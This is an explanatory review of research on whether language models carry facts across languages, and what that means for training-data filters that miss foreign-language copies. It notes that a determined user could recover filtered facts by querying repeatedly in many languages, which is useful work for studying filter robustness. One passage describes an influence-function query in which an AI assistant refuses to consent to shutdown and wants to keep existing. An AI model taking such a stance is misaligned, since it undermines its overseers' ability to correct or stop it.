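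The harder problem for the user is recognizing the right answer. When the model made 13 attempts and chose the language each time, at least one attempt was correct for 81.7 percent of questions, but combining the attempts gave a correct answer for only 59.3 percent. Some of the 81.7 percent is luck, because 13 attempts in the language of the question produced at least one correct answer for 71.6 percent. If a fact survives in only one language, the correct answer may appear once among a dozen confident wrong ones, and a majority vote will discard it. A method meant to let minority answers win did barely better than a vote (54.0 against 53.4 percent on the fixed list). This difficulty protects a developer less when the user can test each candidate answer, for example by measuring a melting point, than when the user may have no way to choose, as with an obscure date.

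All of these experiments used unfiltered models, so they can't show how often a few missed copies are enough for a model to store a fact. A developer can investigate that by questioning a filtered model as a determined user would, several times in every language in the corpus and with reasoning switched on. If the correct answer comes up no more often than chance, that is much stronger evidence than a wrong answer in English that the filter kept the fact out.

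## Evidence from inside models: influence and shared features

Much of the evidence that sharing grows with model size comes from studying models' internals rather than questioning them. Most of this research is by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Some of the studies trace an answer back to the training texts that made it more likely. The rest compare a model's internal activity when it reads the same text in different languages.

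### What an influence function estimates

Researchers can estimate what one training text contributed to a model's answer with an influence function, a technique from statistics. It estimates, from the finished model alone, how the answer would differ if the model had been trained without that text. Measuring the difference directly would mean training the model with the text and again without it, which would cost far too much for a large model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the technique to models of up to 52 billion parameters.

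They begin with a query, which consists of a prompt ("Water is composed of") and a completion ("hydrogen and oxygen"). The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each parameter, work out how much a small change would raise or lower the logarithm of the completion's probability.
2. Take a training sequence and work out in which direction one more copy of it would push each parameter.
3. Adjust these pushes for the rest of the training data. A push has less effect where it would disturb the model's predictions on many other texts.
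4. Multiply each adjusted push by that parameter's effect on the completion, and add up the results.

In symbols:

influence of *z* = −∇*f*ᵀ (*G* + *λI*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is the log-probability of the completion, *L*(*z*) is the model's prediction error on the training sequence *z*, and ∇ is the list of slopes, one per parameter. The matrix *G* describes how much the model's predictions change when its parameters change, *I* is the identity matrix, and the constant *λ* penalizes large changes to the parameters.

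An influence of 1 means that one more copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. An influence of 0.1 would raise it by about a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 percent. In the largest model, influences above 0.1 were rare for the eight queries that Grosse and colleagues plotted, and no sequence reached 1. They conclude that the model learned these completions from many sequences together. This is only weak evidence against the idea that one copy missed by a filter is enough to teach a model a fact. An extra copy can't add much when the model already gives the answer a high probability, but the first copy of an otherwise absent fact might add more.

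The estimate also describes only small changes around the finished model, so it can miss larger reorganisations during training. Earlier research found that influence functions often fail to match the results of retraining. Grosse and colleagues therefore tested theirs more narrowly, by checking whether they predicted how the finished model would change if it gave one sequence more weight while keeping its other predictions nearly the same. They left out the parameters of the attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and searched only part of the training corpus.

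### Influence across languages

The four models had about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. In the smallest, the most influential sequences often had little in common with the query beyond a few shared words. In one query, an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would prefer to "continue existing". For the smallest model, the top sequences included an article about an Israeli coalition government that had no right to "continue existing". For the largest, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew prepares to abandon its computer, Hal.

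Grosse and colleagues used this shutdown query and the one about water to test whether influence crosses languages. For each model, they took the ten English training sequences that most influenced each query, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and calculated how much the same sequences influenced the translations. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and rose gradually with model size. The claim that larger models share more between languages comes from this result.

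The result rests on two queries, two target languages and ten sequences per query and model. Only the water query concerns a fact, and Korean and Turkish texts state that fact too. The experiment therefore suggests that an English text strengthens an answer in Korean, but it can't show that English texts alone would have been enough to teach it. Grosse and colleagues also present the influences as shaded cells without numbers, so readers can see that influence rises but not by how much.

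Each model had its own top ten sequences, which complicates the comparison between models. A sequence that influences the smallest model because it shares a phrase with the English query has little influence on the Korean query, which doesn't contain that phrase. The growth may therefore come partly from the larger models having different English texts in their top tens, and not from the same text becoming more useful in Korean. This matters less for the water query, since even the smallest model's top sequences for simple factual queries often contained the information needed.

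A general increase in influence probably isn't the explanation. In the English examples that Grosse and colleagues print, single sequences influenced the largest model less than the smallest. For a query about how economists measure inflation, the figures were 0.055 for the largest model and 0.122 for the smallest. If English text influences English queries less but Korean queries more as models grow, something about the relation between the languages has changed.

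Even so, the experiment doesn't measure the value of a foreign-language exposure relative to a same-language one. That would require comparing the influence of English and Korean sequences on the Korean query, and Grosse and colleagues didn't calculate the influence of Korean sequences. If Korean sequences became more influential at the same rate as English ones, the cross-lingual equivalence score would stay flat.

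Their work also found a limit to sharing that persisted in larger models. When a query asked for a translation from English into Mandarin, training texts with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had a lot of influence. Putting the Mandarin first in one such text cut its influence on the largest model from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. The model had apparently learned little from the reversed text about translating from English into Mandarin. But the estimate could be missing generalisation that builds up over the whole of training.

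### Features and attribution graphs

The other approach is to examine what happens inside a model while it processes a prompt. A model's neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network to reproduce the model's internal activity using a much larger set of units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a word, a language or a concept, and researchers label them by reading the texts that activate them.

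Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. For each prompt, they drew an attribution graph, in which points are features and arrows show how strongly one feature raises or lowers the activity of another, or the probability of an output. They removed weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings.

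Because the second network reproduces the model imperfectly, an attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the model works. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes.

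In one of these cases, the model completed a sentence asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs looked similar. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages and led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the prompt's language and determined which word for "large" the model produced. Of 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were important enough to remain in all three graphs.

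The interventions support this reading. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features found with an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also taken from an English prompt, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer. The synonym features changed the answer only at about four times their normal strength, so the experiment shows more about what these features can do when amplified than about how much they contribute in ordinary use.

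### Measuring the overlap

To see how common such sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many subjects, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If a paragraph activates 100 features in English and 100 in French, and 50 are the same, the overlap is 50 out of 150, or a third. As a baseline, they compared unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages.

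The overlap was low in the layers nearest the input and the output and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that the proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model, which it doesn't name.

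Comparing two models can show a difference but not a trend. The models may have differed in training data as well as size, and a larger share of Chinese text could plausibly raise the overlap by itself. Each model also has a separate set of features, so some of the difference could come from how well each set captures its model's activity.

In a note on preliminary work at Anthropic, published six months later in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) reported that the overlap also increased with the length of the text. This could be an artefact, for instance if features that track position in a text, regardless of its meaning, inflated the score. Or the model may build up a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text, and that representation might be more alike across languages.

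To test whether the overlap grows because the model's representation becomes richer or because of features that ignore meaning, researchers compared the first and last sentences of English and French versions of the same paragraphs. The last sentences shared more features than the first, even though they were not longer on average. When the paragraphs were unrelated, the last sentences shared fewer features than the first. Features that ignore meaning should have raised the overlap for unrelated text too, so the result favours a richer representation.

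Jermyn and Gurnee did not repeat the comparison between model sizes, but their finding suggests that the doubling may not fully apply to short questions. Lindsey and colleagues measured overlap on whole paragraphs, while a factual question is often a single short sentence. If features converge as context accumulates, a model answering "Who dubs Brad Pitt into German?" has little context in which to reach a shared representation.

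### The same object in prose and drawings

Features can also respond to the same thing in several formats. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in another of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, studied ASCII art, which arranges keyboard characters into an image, and SVG, a code that describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions and colours. They removed every comment that might name the object, and found that a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was active on descriptions of eyes in several languages was also active on the eyes of an ASCII face and on the circles that represent eyes in SVG code.

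The response depended on context. An @ sign activated the eye feature only after the preceding lines suggested a face, and an SVG circle activated it only after a larger circle had established the head. In a dog a person had drawn in SVG, no nose feature was active because the code listed the nose before the eyes. When Tarng and colleagues moved the line for the nose below the eyes, nose features became active. The mouth feature was also sometimes active on the wrong part, and in one rearranged drawing it was most active on the dog's red collar.

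Some features also worked in the other direction, from ordinary text to drawings. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Tarng and colleagues used ordinary sentences to find a feature that normally precedes the word "smile". Suppressing it made the model draw a frowning face in both SVG and ASCII.

This is good evidence that a model can connect a word with a drawing that doesn't contain the word, and a keyword filter would miss such a drawing. But the evidence is about recognising objects, and eyes and smiles are among the most common things that people draw and write about. Tarng and colleagues didn't test whether a model could state a fact in a sentence if its training data contained that fact only as a drawing. They found features that connect words with drawings in models from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Sonnet 4.5, but didn't measure whether larger models have more of them.

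### Shared features in other models

Researchers outside Anthropic have also found shared features, including in much smaller models. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 percent of the data. They scored each feature from 0, if it was active in only one language, to 1, if it was active equally often in all five. Scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The same pattern appeared in a model trained without any English and in Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, but not in a still smaller model with only four layers.

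Harrasse and colleagues' models are less than a quarter of the size of Grosse and colleagues' smallest model, which showed almost no influence between languages. The training data may explain the discrepancy, since Harrasse and colleagues used a deliberately multilingual corpus and Grosse and colleagues' smallest model may have been trained on little Korean or Turkish. Or shared features may not be enough for an English text to affect a Korean answer. Either way, a model doesn't need billions of parameters to develop shared features, so size can't be the only cause.

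Despite their shared features, the models still did best in English, even when all five languages had equal shares of the data. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues trained copies of the model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and looked at which features changed. Most of the change was in the late layers, where the model turns a shared representation into words of a particular language. Arabic also caused problems at the input because many of its tokens were small fragments, which the early layers had to reassemble into words before they could represent the meaning. Harrasse and colleagues caution that much larger models may work differently.

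In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied grammar in two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and Aya 23. For each language, they trained simple classifiers to detect concepts such as gender, number and tense from the model's internal activity. They identified the 32 features that mattered most to each classifier. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one feature was among the most important in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

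The classifiers depended on the shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, close to chance. The overlap between languages was similar in both models, although Llama 3 trained mostly on English and Aya's developers designed it for 23 languages. This confirms that models other than Claude also share features across languages. But the two models are the same size, so the study can't show whether sharing increases with size.

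### From a shared concept to a shared fact

Anthropic concludes from its findings that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another. Shared features make this possible, because if a question activates the same features in Turkish and English, any connection the model has learned from those features to an answer should be available in both languages.

In Lindsey and colleagues' best-known example, they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, a group of features for Texas and another for naming a capital together activated features for naming Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it named something that wasn't a capital.

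The concept of a capital is therefore separate from the knowledge of which city is the capital of which state. A model could use one "capital" feature in every language and still not connect Texas to Austin, or connect them only when it reads English. Lindsey and colleagues studied this prompt only in English, so the example doesn't show whether the model makes the connection in other languages.

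Suppose that only Turkish web pages report that a small district has moved its capital to another town. A model that learned this from them could still fail to answer in English, for any of several reasons:

- The English spelling of the district's name may not activate the features that the model formed while reading Turkish. The experiments in which models answered better when given a name in its original script suggest that this happens.
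- The connection between the district and the town may run through features that are active only in Turkish text.
- The model may reach the right town internally but have too weak a path to its English name, as with the late layers in Harrasse and colleagues' models.

Words like "small" and "eye" are much less likely to have these problems. They occur so often in every major language that a model has many chances to align them, while an obscure district may appear in only a handful of texts in one language. High overlap on common concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model shares rare facts across languages. In other pretraining experiments, models trained on a language and a clone of it encoded in separate tokens learned both similarly but still didn't share facts between them.

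The overlap measurements are also limited because they record what a model does with a text in front of it. A model can represent the English and French versions of a paragraph about a bridge alike without having known any of the facts beforehand, because the paragraph supplies them. Recalling those facts from memory is a different task and much harder across languages, as Gemini 2.0 Flash's results with and without the source passage showed.

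Limited evidence also suggests that facts depend on parts of a model that are less widely shared. In Grosse and colleagues' largest model, the influence on simple factual completions, including the one about water, was strongest in the upper layers. In Claude, features near the output were the most specific to one language. The comparison is only suggestive, because these are different models and Grosse and colleagues also cite research that places factual knowledge in the middle layers. But if factual connections lie partly in the upper layers, the overlap in the middle layers would overstate how much knowledge the languages share.

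A doubling of shared features is compatible with the modest growth that Bajpai and colleagues measured in their Hardness Adjusted Transfer scores, because a larger model may represent a question in Hindi almost as it would in German and still reach the answer less reliably in Hindi. Influence functions could test whether models share facts across languages more directly than feature overlap does. Researchers would need to find facts that the corpus states in only one language, then calculate how much the texts containing them influence answers in another language, using models of several sizes.

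## Pretraining experiments with invented facts

Gaber and colleagues invented Cultramive, a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, so they know exactly where their models could have learned about it. But inserting invented facts during pretraining requires training a new model for every condition, which limits researchers to a few models, all of them small by commercial standards.

### How much a foreign exposure is worth

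Gaber and colleagues wrote 64 templates for facts about companies, podcasts, tools and the like, and had a language model fill each one 32 times with made-up names and attributes, which gave 2,048 facts. Another model translated the facts into Arabic and Russian, spelling the names in the local script. It also wrote 200 to 300 short documents about each fact in each language, such as advertisements, news items and forum replies. The researchers tested recall with five four-option multiple-choice questions about each fact in each language, which they kept out of the training data.

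They then divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Each group had a different combination of exposures, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in one language and 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 in the other. One group, for example, appeared about 1,000 times in Arabic and never in English. After training, they fitted this equation to the results for all the facts:

acc_A = α + β_A × N_A + β_B × N_B

Here acc_A is the share of questions about a fact that the model answers correctly in language A, and N_A and N_B are the numbers of exposures in the two languages. The constant α is the predicted accuracy with no exposures. β_A is the gain in accuracy from one more exposure in language A, and β_B is the gain from one more exposure in language B. The cross-lingual equivalence score is the ratio of the two gains:

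CL_eq = 100 × β_B / β_A

For English questions, the smaller English–Arabic model had a β_A of 0.00049 and a β_B of about 0.000003, so a thousand English exposures raised accuracy by 49 percentage points and a thousand Arabic exposures raised it by 0.3. The ratio of β_B to β_A is 0.64 percent, and averaging it with the ratio for Arabic questions gives 0.9 percent.

The smaller models had 360 million parameters and trained on 7.2 billion tokens, half in each language. The larger ones had 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. The last column of the table is 100 divided by the score.

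| Languages | Parameters | CL_eq (percent) | Foreign exposures worth one native exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9 | 111 |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9 | 53 |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9 | 17 |

The Arabic text was machine-translated from English web pages, which might have made the two languages artificially similar, but the Russian text was not translated and gave much the same result. The small English–Arabic model scored 1.3 percent on a second set of invented facts, about people with common first and last names, so the strange names in the first set are not the only cause of the low scores.

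The languages did help each other in another way. The small model predicted English text slightly better when it trained on English and Arabic than when it trained on the English half alone, even though almost none of the facts carried over from Arabic to English.

### Does the score rise with size?

The value of a foreign exposure relative to a native one grew more than sixfold, from 0.9 percent in the smaller model to 5.9 percent in the larger one. The number of foreign exposures needed to match one native exposure fell from 111 to 17. But the larger model still lost 94 percent of the value of each foreign exposure. Gaber and colleagues emphasise this loss and conclude that scale weakens the barrier between languages without removing it.

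The growth in the score might still be a reason to worry about filters. With another twentyfold increase in size, the score would reach nearly 40 percent if it grew by the same factor, or 11 percent if it rose by the same number of points. We can't tell from two models which is closer to the truth, and the models differ in training data as well as size.

It isn't clear that the score rose with model size. The small model's 95 percent confidence interval, −5.5 to 7.4 percent, includes the larger model's score of 5.9 percent. Gaber and colleagues trained only one model per condition, and they warn against interpreting differences of a few points. They report significance tests for their main comparisons, but not for the comparison between the two sizes.

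Fitting a straight line is another problem, because accuracy levels off as exposures increase. In models trained on only one language, it rose from about 34 percent with no exposures to 96 percent with 1,000, and most of the gain came in the first 300. Given the exposure counts used in the experiment, the line's slope depends almost entirely on the difference between facts with 1,000 exposures and all the others.

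This could raise a larger model's score even if it transfers no more than a smaller one. Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of questions correctly on facts with up to 100 native exposures and 90 percent on facts with 1,000. A larger model learns faster and gets 75 and 95 percent. In both models, 1,000 foreign exposures add one point. The score still rises from roughly 2 to 5 percent, because the gain from native exposures is 20 points in the larger model and 50 in the small one.

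Gaber and colleagues also tried a formula that allows for the curve:

acc_A = *a* × log(N_A + *w* × N_B + 1) + *b*

In this version, *w* is the number of native exposures that one foreign exposure is worth, while *a* and *b* stretch and shift the curve. The formula explains 92 percent of the variation in accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 58 percent for the line. With this formula, the score is 0.15 percent for the small model and 0.09 percent for the large one, so it no longer rises with model size. The researchers still prefer the line, because changes in *a*, *b* and *w* can offset one another and the data don't determine *w* very precisely. That is a fair reason to distrust the value of *w*. But the rise appears only with the line, which fits worse, so it is weak evidence that transfer grows with scale.

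The 17-to-1 rate may also mislead a developer who filters training data. It is an average over large doses, and no one tested whether 17 Arabic documents have the same effect as one English document. It also pools facts the model had seen often in the language of the question with facts it had never seen in that language. A filter that removes the English copies of a text but misses the Arabic ones leaves facts of the second kind. If early exposures teach the most, Arabic text could help more with these facts than the pooled score suggests. The most relevant result would be English accuracy on facts with 1,000 Arabic exposures and no English ones, but the score combines this group with 15 others.

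### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in script, grammar, vocabulary and tokens, and any of these differences might stop a model from sharing a fact between the two languages. To isolate the effect of tokens, Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and a clone of English. They gave every token a duplicate with its own number. If "bicycle" is token 5,000 in the original, it is token 70,536 in the clone. Grammar, meaning and word frequencies stay the same, but the model starts with no information that a token and its duplicate correspond.

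*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) had used the same construction. It argues that clones give an upper bound on how much two natural languages with no tokens in common can share, because no two natural languages are as alike as a language and its clone.

The cloned languages scored −2.6 percent at 360 million parameters and −1.5 percent at 7 billion. Negative scores here are noise around zero. Training on the same documents in both copies didn't help either (−0.1 percent). Unlike the English–Arabic scores, the cloned-language scores show no sign of improving with size under either formula.

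The natural language pairs scored slightly higher than the clones, which should have set an upper bound. The difference may be noise too, but the bound applies only to languages that, like the clones, share no tokens. Real Arabic text contains some tokens that also occur in English, such as punctuation marks and brand names in Latin letters.

Gaber and colleagues compared the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. Both copies had nearly the same internal arrangement, so words close together in one were usually close together in the other. A simple linear transformation could bring many of the matching tokens into rough agreement. Without it, the embeddings of a word and its clone were hardly more alike than those of two random words. Finding the same structure in two languages, as some of the studies of shared features do, therefore does not guarantee that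 facts pass between them.

Next, they forced each token and its clone to share part of their embeddings. When the two embeddings had 20 percent of their numbers in common, the score was 8.6 percent. It rose to 82.7 percent with half in common and 95.8 percent with 90 percent in common. So there is something like a threshold, above which a model shares facts almost completely. The score can also get close to 100 percent when sharing is possible, so the low values for English and Arabic are not a defect of the measure.

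The score was also high, at 59.9 percent, when the clones shared only the most frequent 2 percent of their tokens, which make up half of all running text. This suggests that facts pass much more easily between English and Spanish than between English and Arabic, which fits the results for same-script languages in the tests on released models. But in both natural language pairs in these experiments, the two languages use different scripts, so the exchange rates for these pairs shouldn't be applied to Spanish or German.

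Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, ran a similar test with up to eight copies of English and six model sizes, from about 1 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they recalled facts. Extra copies slowed learning a lot. A model with 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps with eight copies as with one to reach the same error. At every size, models trained on more copies also ended with higher error.

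But a model can avoid this inefficiency. When Howe and Wingate gave matching tokens identical embeddings at the start and then let them change freely, the model learned as efficiently as with a single copy. Ordinary training from a random start doesn't reach this solution. Gaber and colleagues tried the same initialization, and their model scored 78.6 percent because the matching tokens' embeddings drifted apart during training.

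Translations helped less than one might expect, given that they show a model which tokens correspond. Howe and Wingate added texts that appeared first in one copy of English and then in another. Their models soon learned to translate almost perfectly, but with two copies this didn't reduce the penalty, even at 1 billion parameters. With eight copies it did, though at 1 billion parameters only once translations made up half of the training data. Howe and Wingate can't explain why more copies make sharing easier. If the same is true of natural languages, experiments with two languages may underestimate how much a commercial model trained on dozens of them will share.

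Howe and Wingate's evidence on natural languages is limited. They trained models of 87 to 620 million parameters on English and Chinese Wikipedia, once with a normal vocabulary and once with separate tokens for each language. The two versions performed about equally well, as one would expect if the normal model was sharing very little. But all the models were trained on the same amount of text, which was too little for the larger ones, and they say the problem could disappear with scale.

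They also used separate tokens for two English formats, short biographies of invented people and questions with answers. The model could then recall almost none of the facts it had learned in one format when tested in the other. This is a worst case, since real biographies and questions share tokens.

### Writing Arabic with English tokens

If separate tokens are the barrier, giving Arabic and English the same tokens should lower it. Gaber and colleagues built a dictionary of 11 million Arabic word forms and replaced each Arabic word in the training data with an English one, keeping the Arabic word order and grammar. One of their examples reads "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". When two Arabic words had the same English translation, they added a number to the translation of one of them, so that software could convert the text back into Arabic exactly. If a word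 wasn't in the dictionary, they spelled it in Latin letters.

This word-wise translation raised the English–Arabic score to 12.6 percent in the small model, which means about eight Arabic exposures equalled one English exposure. The same method raised the English–Russian score to 23.3 percent. These gains are well outside the margin of error, unlike the difference between model sizes.

The shared tokens have to mean the same thing in both languages. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, the English–Arabic score fell to 3.0 percent. When they spelled all the Arabic words in Latin letters without translating them, the score was −0.3 percent.

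In the 7-billion-parameter model, word-wise translation gave a score of 12.5 percent, almost the same as in the small one, so this measure does not show the rise with size that seemed to appear in ordinary English–Arabic training. Clones with identical tokens share everything by definition, but Arabic written in English tokens still lost seven eighths of the value of each exposure. Although separate tokens are enough to block transfer, removing them does not restore most of it between real languages.

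Part of the remaining gap may come from the invented names. A dictionary is unlikely to contain "Cultramive", so the Arabic name would have to be spelled in Latin letters. Arabic usually omits short vowels, so the result would rarely match the English name. The model would then have to recognise two spellings as one company before it could use the fact. Gaber and colleagues also mention differences in grammar and errors in their dictionary.

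### Accuracy that grows with size

An earlier experiment with invented facts seems to show the opposite trend. *PreAlign* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) trained models on 10 billion tokens of English and only 100 million tokens each of Chinese, German, Arabic and Russian, with the invented facts only in the English text. To test a model in another language, it gave the model four statements, one true and three with the right name replaced by a wrong one, and checked whether the model assigned the highest probability to the true statement. Guessing would give 25 percent.

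They compared ordinary training with PreAlign, a method that first teaches the model to represent words and their translations alike in every layer. During the main training, they replaced 5 percent of the input words with translations to keep this alignment from fading. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four languages. The last column is the score for ordinary training minus 25 percentage points, divided by the score for PreAlign minus 25 percentage points.

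| Parameters | Ordinary training (percent) | PreAlign (percent) | Ordinary gain as a share of PreAlign's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 26.1 | 54.4 | 4% |
| 400 million | 37.8 | 64.7 | 32% |
| 1.3 billion | 46.8 | 72.6 | 46% |

With ordinary training, the smallest model scored close to chance and the largest answered nearly half of the questions correctly. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models align languages spontaneously. Gaber and colleagues reply that absolute accuracy mixes transfer with overall ability, which is their general criticism of the measure.

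The objection is reasonable, because Li and colleagues do not compare exposures in English with exposures in the target languages at each size. But it probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The smallest PreAlign model answered more than half of the questions correctly, although it was only somewhat better than the ordinary model of the same size at predicting text in the four languages. So a model that small can learn the facts from English and understand the questions. The ordinary model's near-random answers must come mostly from a failure to transfer, which became less severe in the larger models. The last column of the table is a crude substitute for a normalised score, since PreAlign's results are not the same as those from learning the facts in the target language. Still, a rise from 4 to 46 percent is hard to attribute to general ability alone.

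The two experiments differ in several other ways that might explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues trained on five languages at once, which may encourage sharing if adding languages has the same effect as adding copies of English. Most of their data was in English, whereas Gaber and colleagues used equal halves. Li and colleagues also made their facts by inserting names into sentence templates. If those names kept their English spelling in the Arabic and Chinese statements, the model had a shared token to connect the languages, which Gaber and colleagues deliberately ruled out.

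The two experiments agree on clones. A 150-million-parameter model with ordinary training answered 26.5 percent of questions in the clone correctly, almost the same as guessing, while PreAlign raised this to 90.3 percent. (The paper's text gives 27.7 and 64.6 percent in one place, but its tables consistently show the figures used here.) Li and colleagues did not repeat the clone test with larger models.

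They also agree that the timing of alignment matters. Li and colleagues found no benefit from aligning words during pretraining and very little from doing it afterwards. Gaber and colleagues tried to align English and Arabic during pretraining by mixing translated words into sentences and by rewarding similar internal activity for matching passages, but neither method raised the score above 2.5 percent. Aligning languages before pretraining to better serve speakers of smaller languages would probably also make copies that the filter missed in those languages more useful to the model.

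### When a model forms one representation of a fact

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) studied why some training data lead to transfer and other data don't, using much smaller models with about 2 million parameters. Their facts were the cities and years in which invented people were born and died. They wrote these facts in two artificial languages, each a set of sentence templates made of random words. The two sets shared no words, but people, cities and years were written the same way in both languages.

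All the models learned to recall facts almost perfectly in the language in which the facts appeared during training. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The models that transferred well represented a fact similarly in both languages from early in training. The others went through a phase in which they represented two sentences in the same language more similarly than two sentences stating the same fact in different languages. A score based on this similarity had a correlation of about 0.97 with accuracy in the other language.

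Blum and colleagues attribute the split to how much a model gains from recognising the language. Early on, it hasn't learned where anyone was born, so it can only guess common cities. If Madrid appears more often in one language than in the other, knowing the language improves the guess. The model then comes to represent the language strongly and stores facts separately for each language. If every city is equally common in both, knowing the language doesn't help, and there is less reason to store the facts separately.

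Researchers added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways, with each fact appearing in only one language. One version evened out how often each city or year appeared in the two languages, and the other exaggerated the existing differences. The exaggerated version consistently produced the worst transfer. Transfer here depended on how often an answer such as "Madrid" occurred in each language, not on how often any particular fact appeared in training.

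Transfer is also weaker when the language is easy to recognise. It improved when the researchers split the text into single letters instead of whole words, so that one token no longer identified the language. Writing one language in capitals and the other in lower case made transfer worse again. This may be why languages with a unique script, such as Greek, share less with others than their vocabulary or history would suggest.

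Stating more of the facts in both languages also helped. One model with 30 percent of the facts in both languages reached perfect accuracy across languages, while an otherwise similar model with 8 percent did not. Such parallel facts show the model which sentences correspond, and they also even out the frequencies of cities and years. Blum and colleagues found that evening out the frequencies improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages. Training for ten times as long, or on ten times as many facts, did not improve transfer.

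They also tried models with a tenth as many parameters and ten times as many, and report that size made no substantial difference. This is further evidence that scale alone does not make models share facts across languages, but their largest models had only about 20 million parameters and could already learn the whole dataset.

Their models transferred far more than the English–Arabic ones, although the sentence templates shared no words. This is probably because each person's name was the same token in both languages, which let the model retrieve facts about that person in either language. This may be a problem for filters, because Arabic and Chinese scientific texts often keep gene names, chemical formulas and Latin species names in Latin letters. A fact about a named gene may therefore transfer from Chinese to English more easily than a fact about Cultramive, whose name the researchers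 respelled in every script. None of these experiments tested such technical terms.

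## Adding or withholding a fact in one language

Unlike invented facts, the real facts a filter has to remove come with a lot of other text about the same people and places, and a model may be able to infer a deleted fact from that text. To study this, researchers have removed real facts from the training text in one language while leaving them in another. Others have added new facts in a single language to models that had already finished pretraining.

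### Removing facts from Persian text

*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* comes closest to testing a filter that works in only one language. A team at Linköping University took a model with 572 million parameters, trained on about 187 billion tokens of English, and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text from which they had removed 500 facts. They mixed in some English to keep the model from losing what it had learned. If the model then correctly answered a Persian question about one of the removed facts, it had either carried the answer over from English or guessed.

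The team's collection of facts, called SIFT, has 25 facts for each of 20 relations, such as capital, occupation and place of death. Of the 500 facts, 386 are about subjects known around the world and 114 are about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. All the subjects appear often enough in Persian text for their removal to matter. The team left out a few subjects, such as Iran and Microsoft, because deleting every sentence about them would have changed the corpus too much.

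In the mildest removal, the team deleted only sentences that named both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Einstein and physics, in any of their usual Persian spellings. This removed 0.6 percent of the Persian tokens. In the strictest, they deleted every sentence that named the subject, which removed 8.5 percent. Losing that much text might make the model worse at Persian in general, so the team also trained a control model on a corpus that had lost a similar amount (7.8 percent), chosen at random from sentences that mentioned no subject or object from SIFT. In another version, they replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that still contained its name, to see whether knowing the Persian spelling would help the model connect the name with what it had learned in English.

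To test a fact, the team filled a gap in a Persian sentence with the right answer and four wrong ones, and counted the version the model gave the highest probability as its answer. The wrong answers were hard distractors, meaning they were close to the right one. For an Iranian's birthplace they were other large Iranian cities, and for a capital they included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours. With easier options, such as one Iranian city and four foreign ones for an Iranian poet's birthplace, the model could answer from the poet's name alone.

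The table gives the results with hard distractors, in percent. The transfer rate is from English to Persian.

| Persian training text | Persian accuracy | Transfer rate | Persian accuracy on facts answered wrongly in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full corpus | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| No sentence naming subject and object together | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| No sentence naming the subject | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
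| Neutral sentences about the subject instead | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |
| Similar amount removed at random | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |

Random removal made no real difference, so the drop in the other rows comes from losing the facts and not from having less text.

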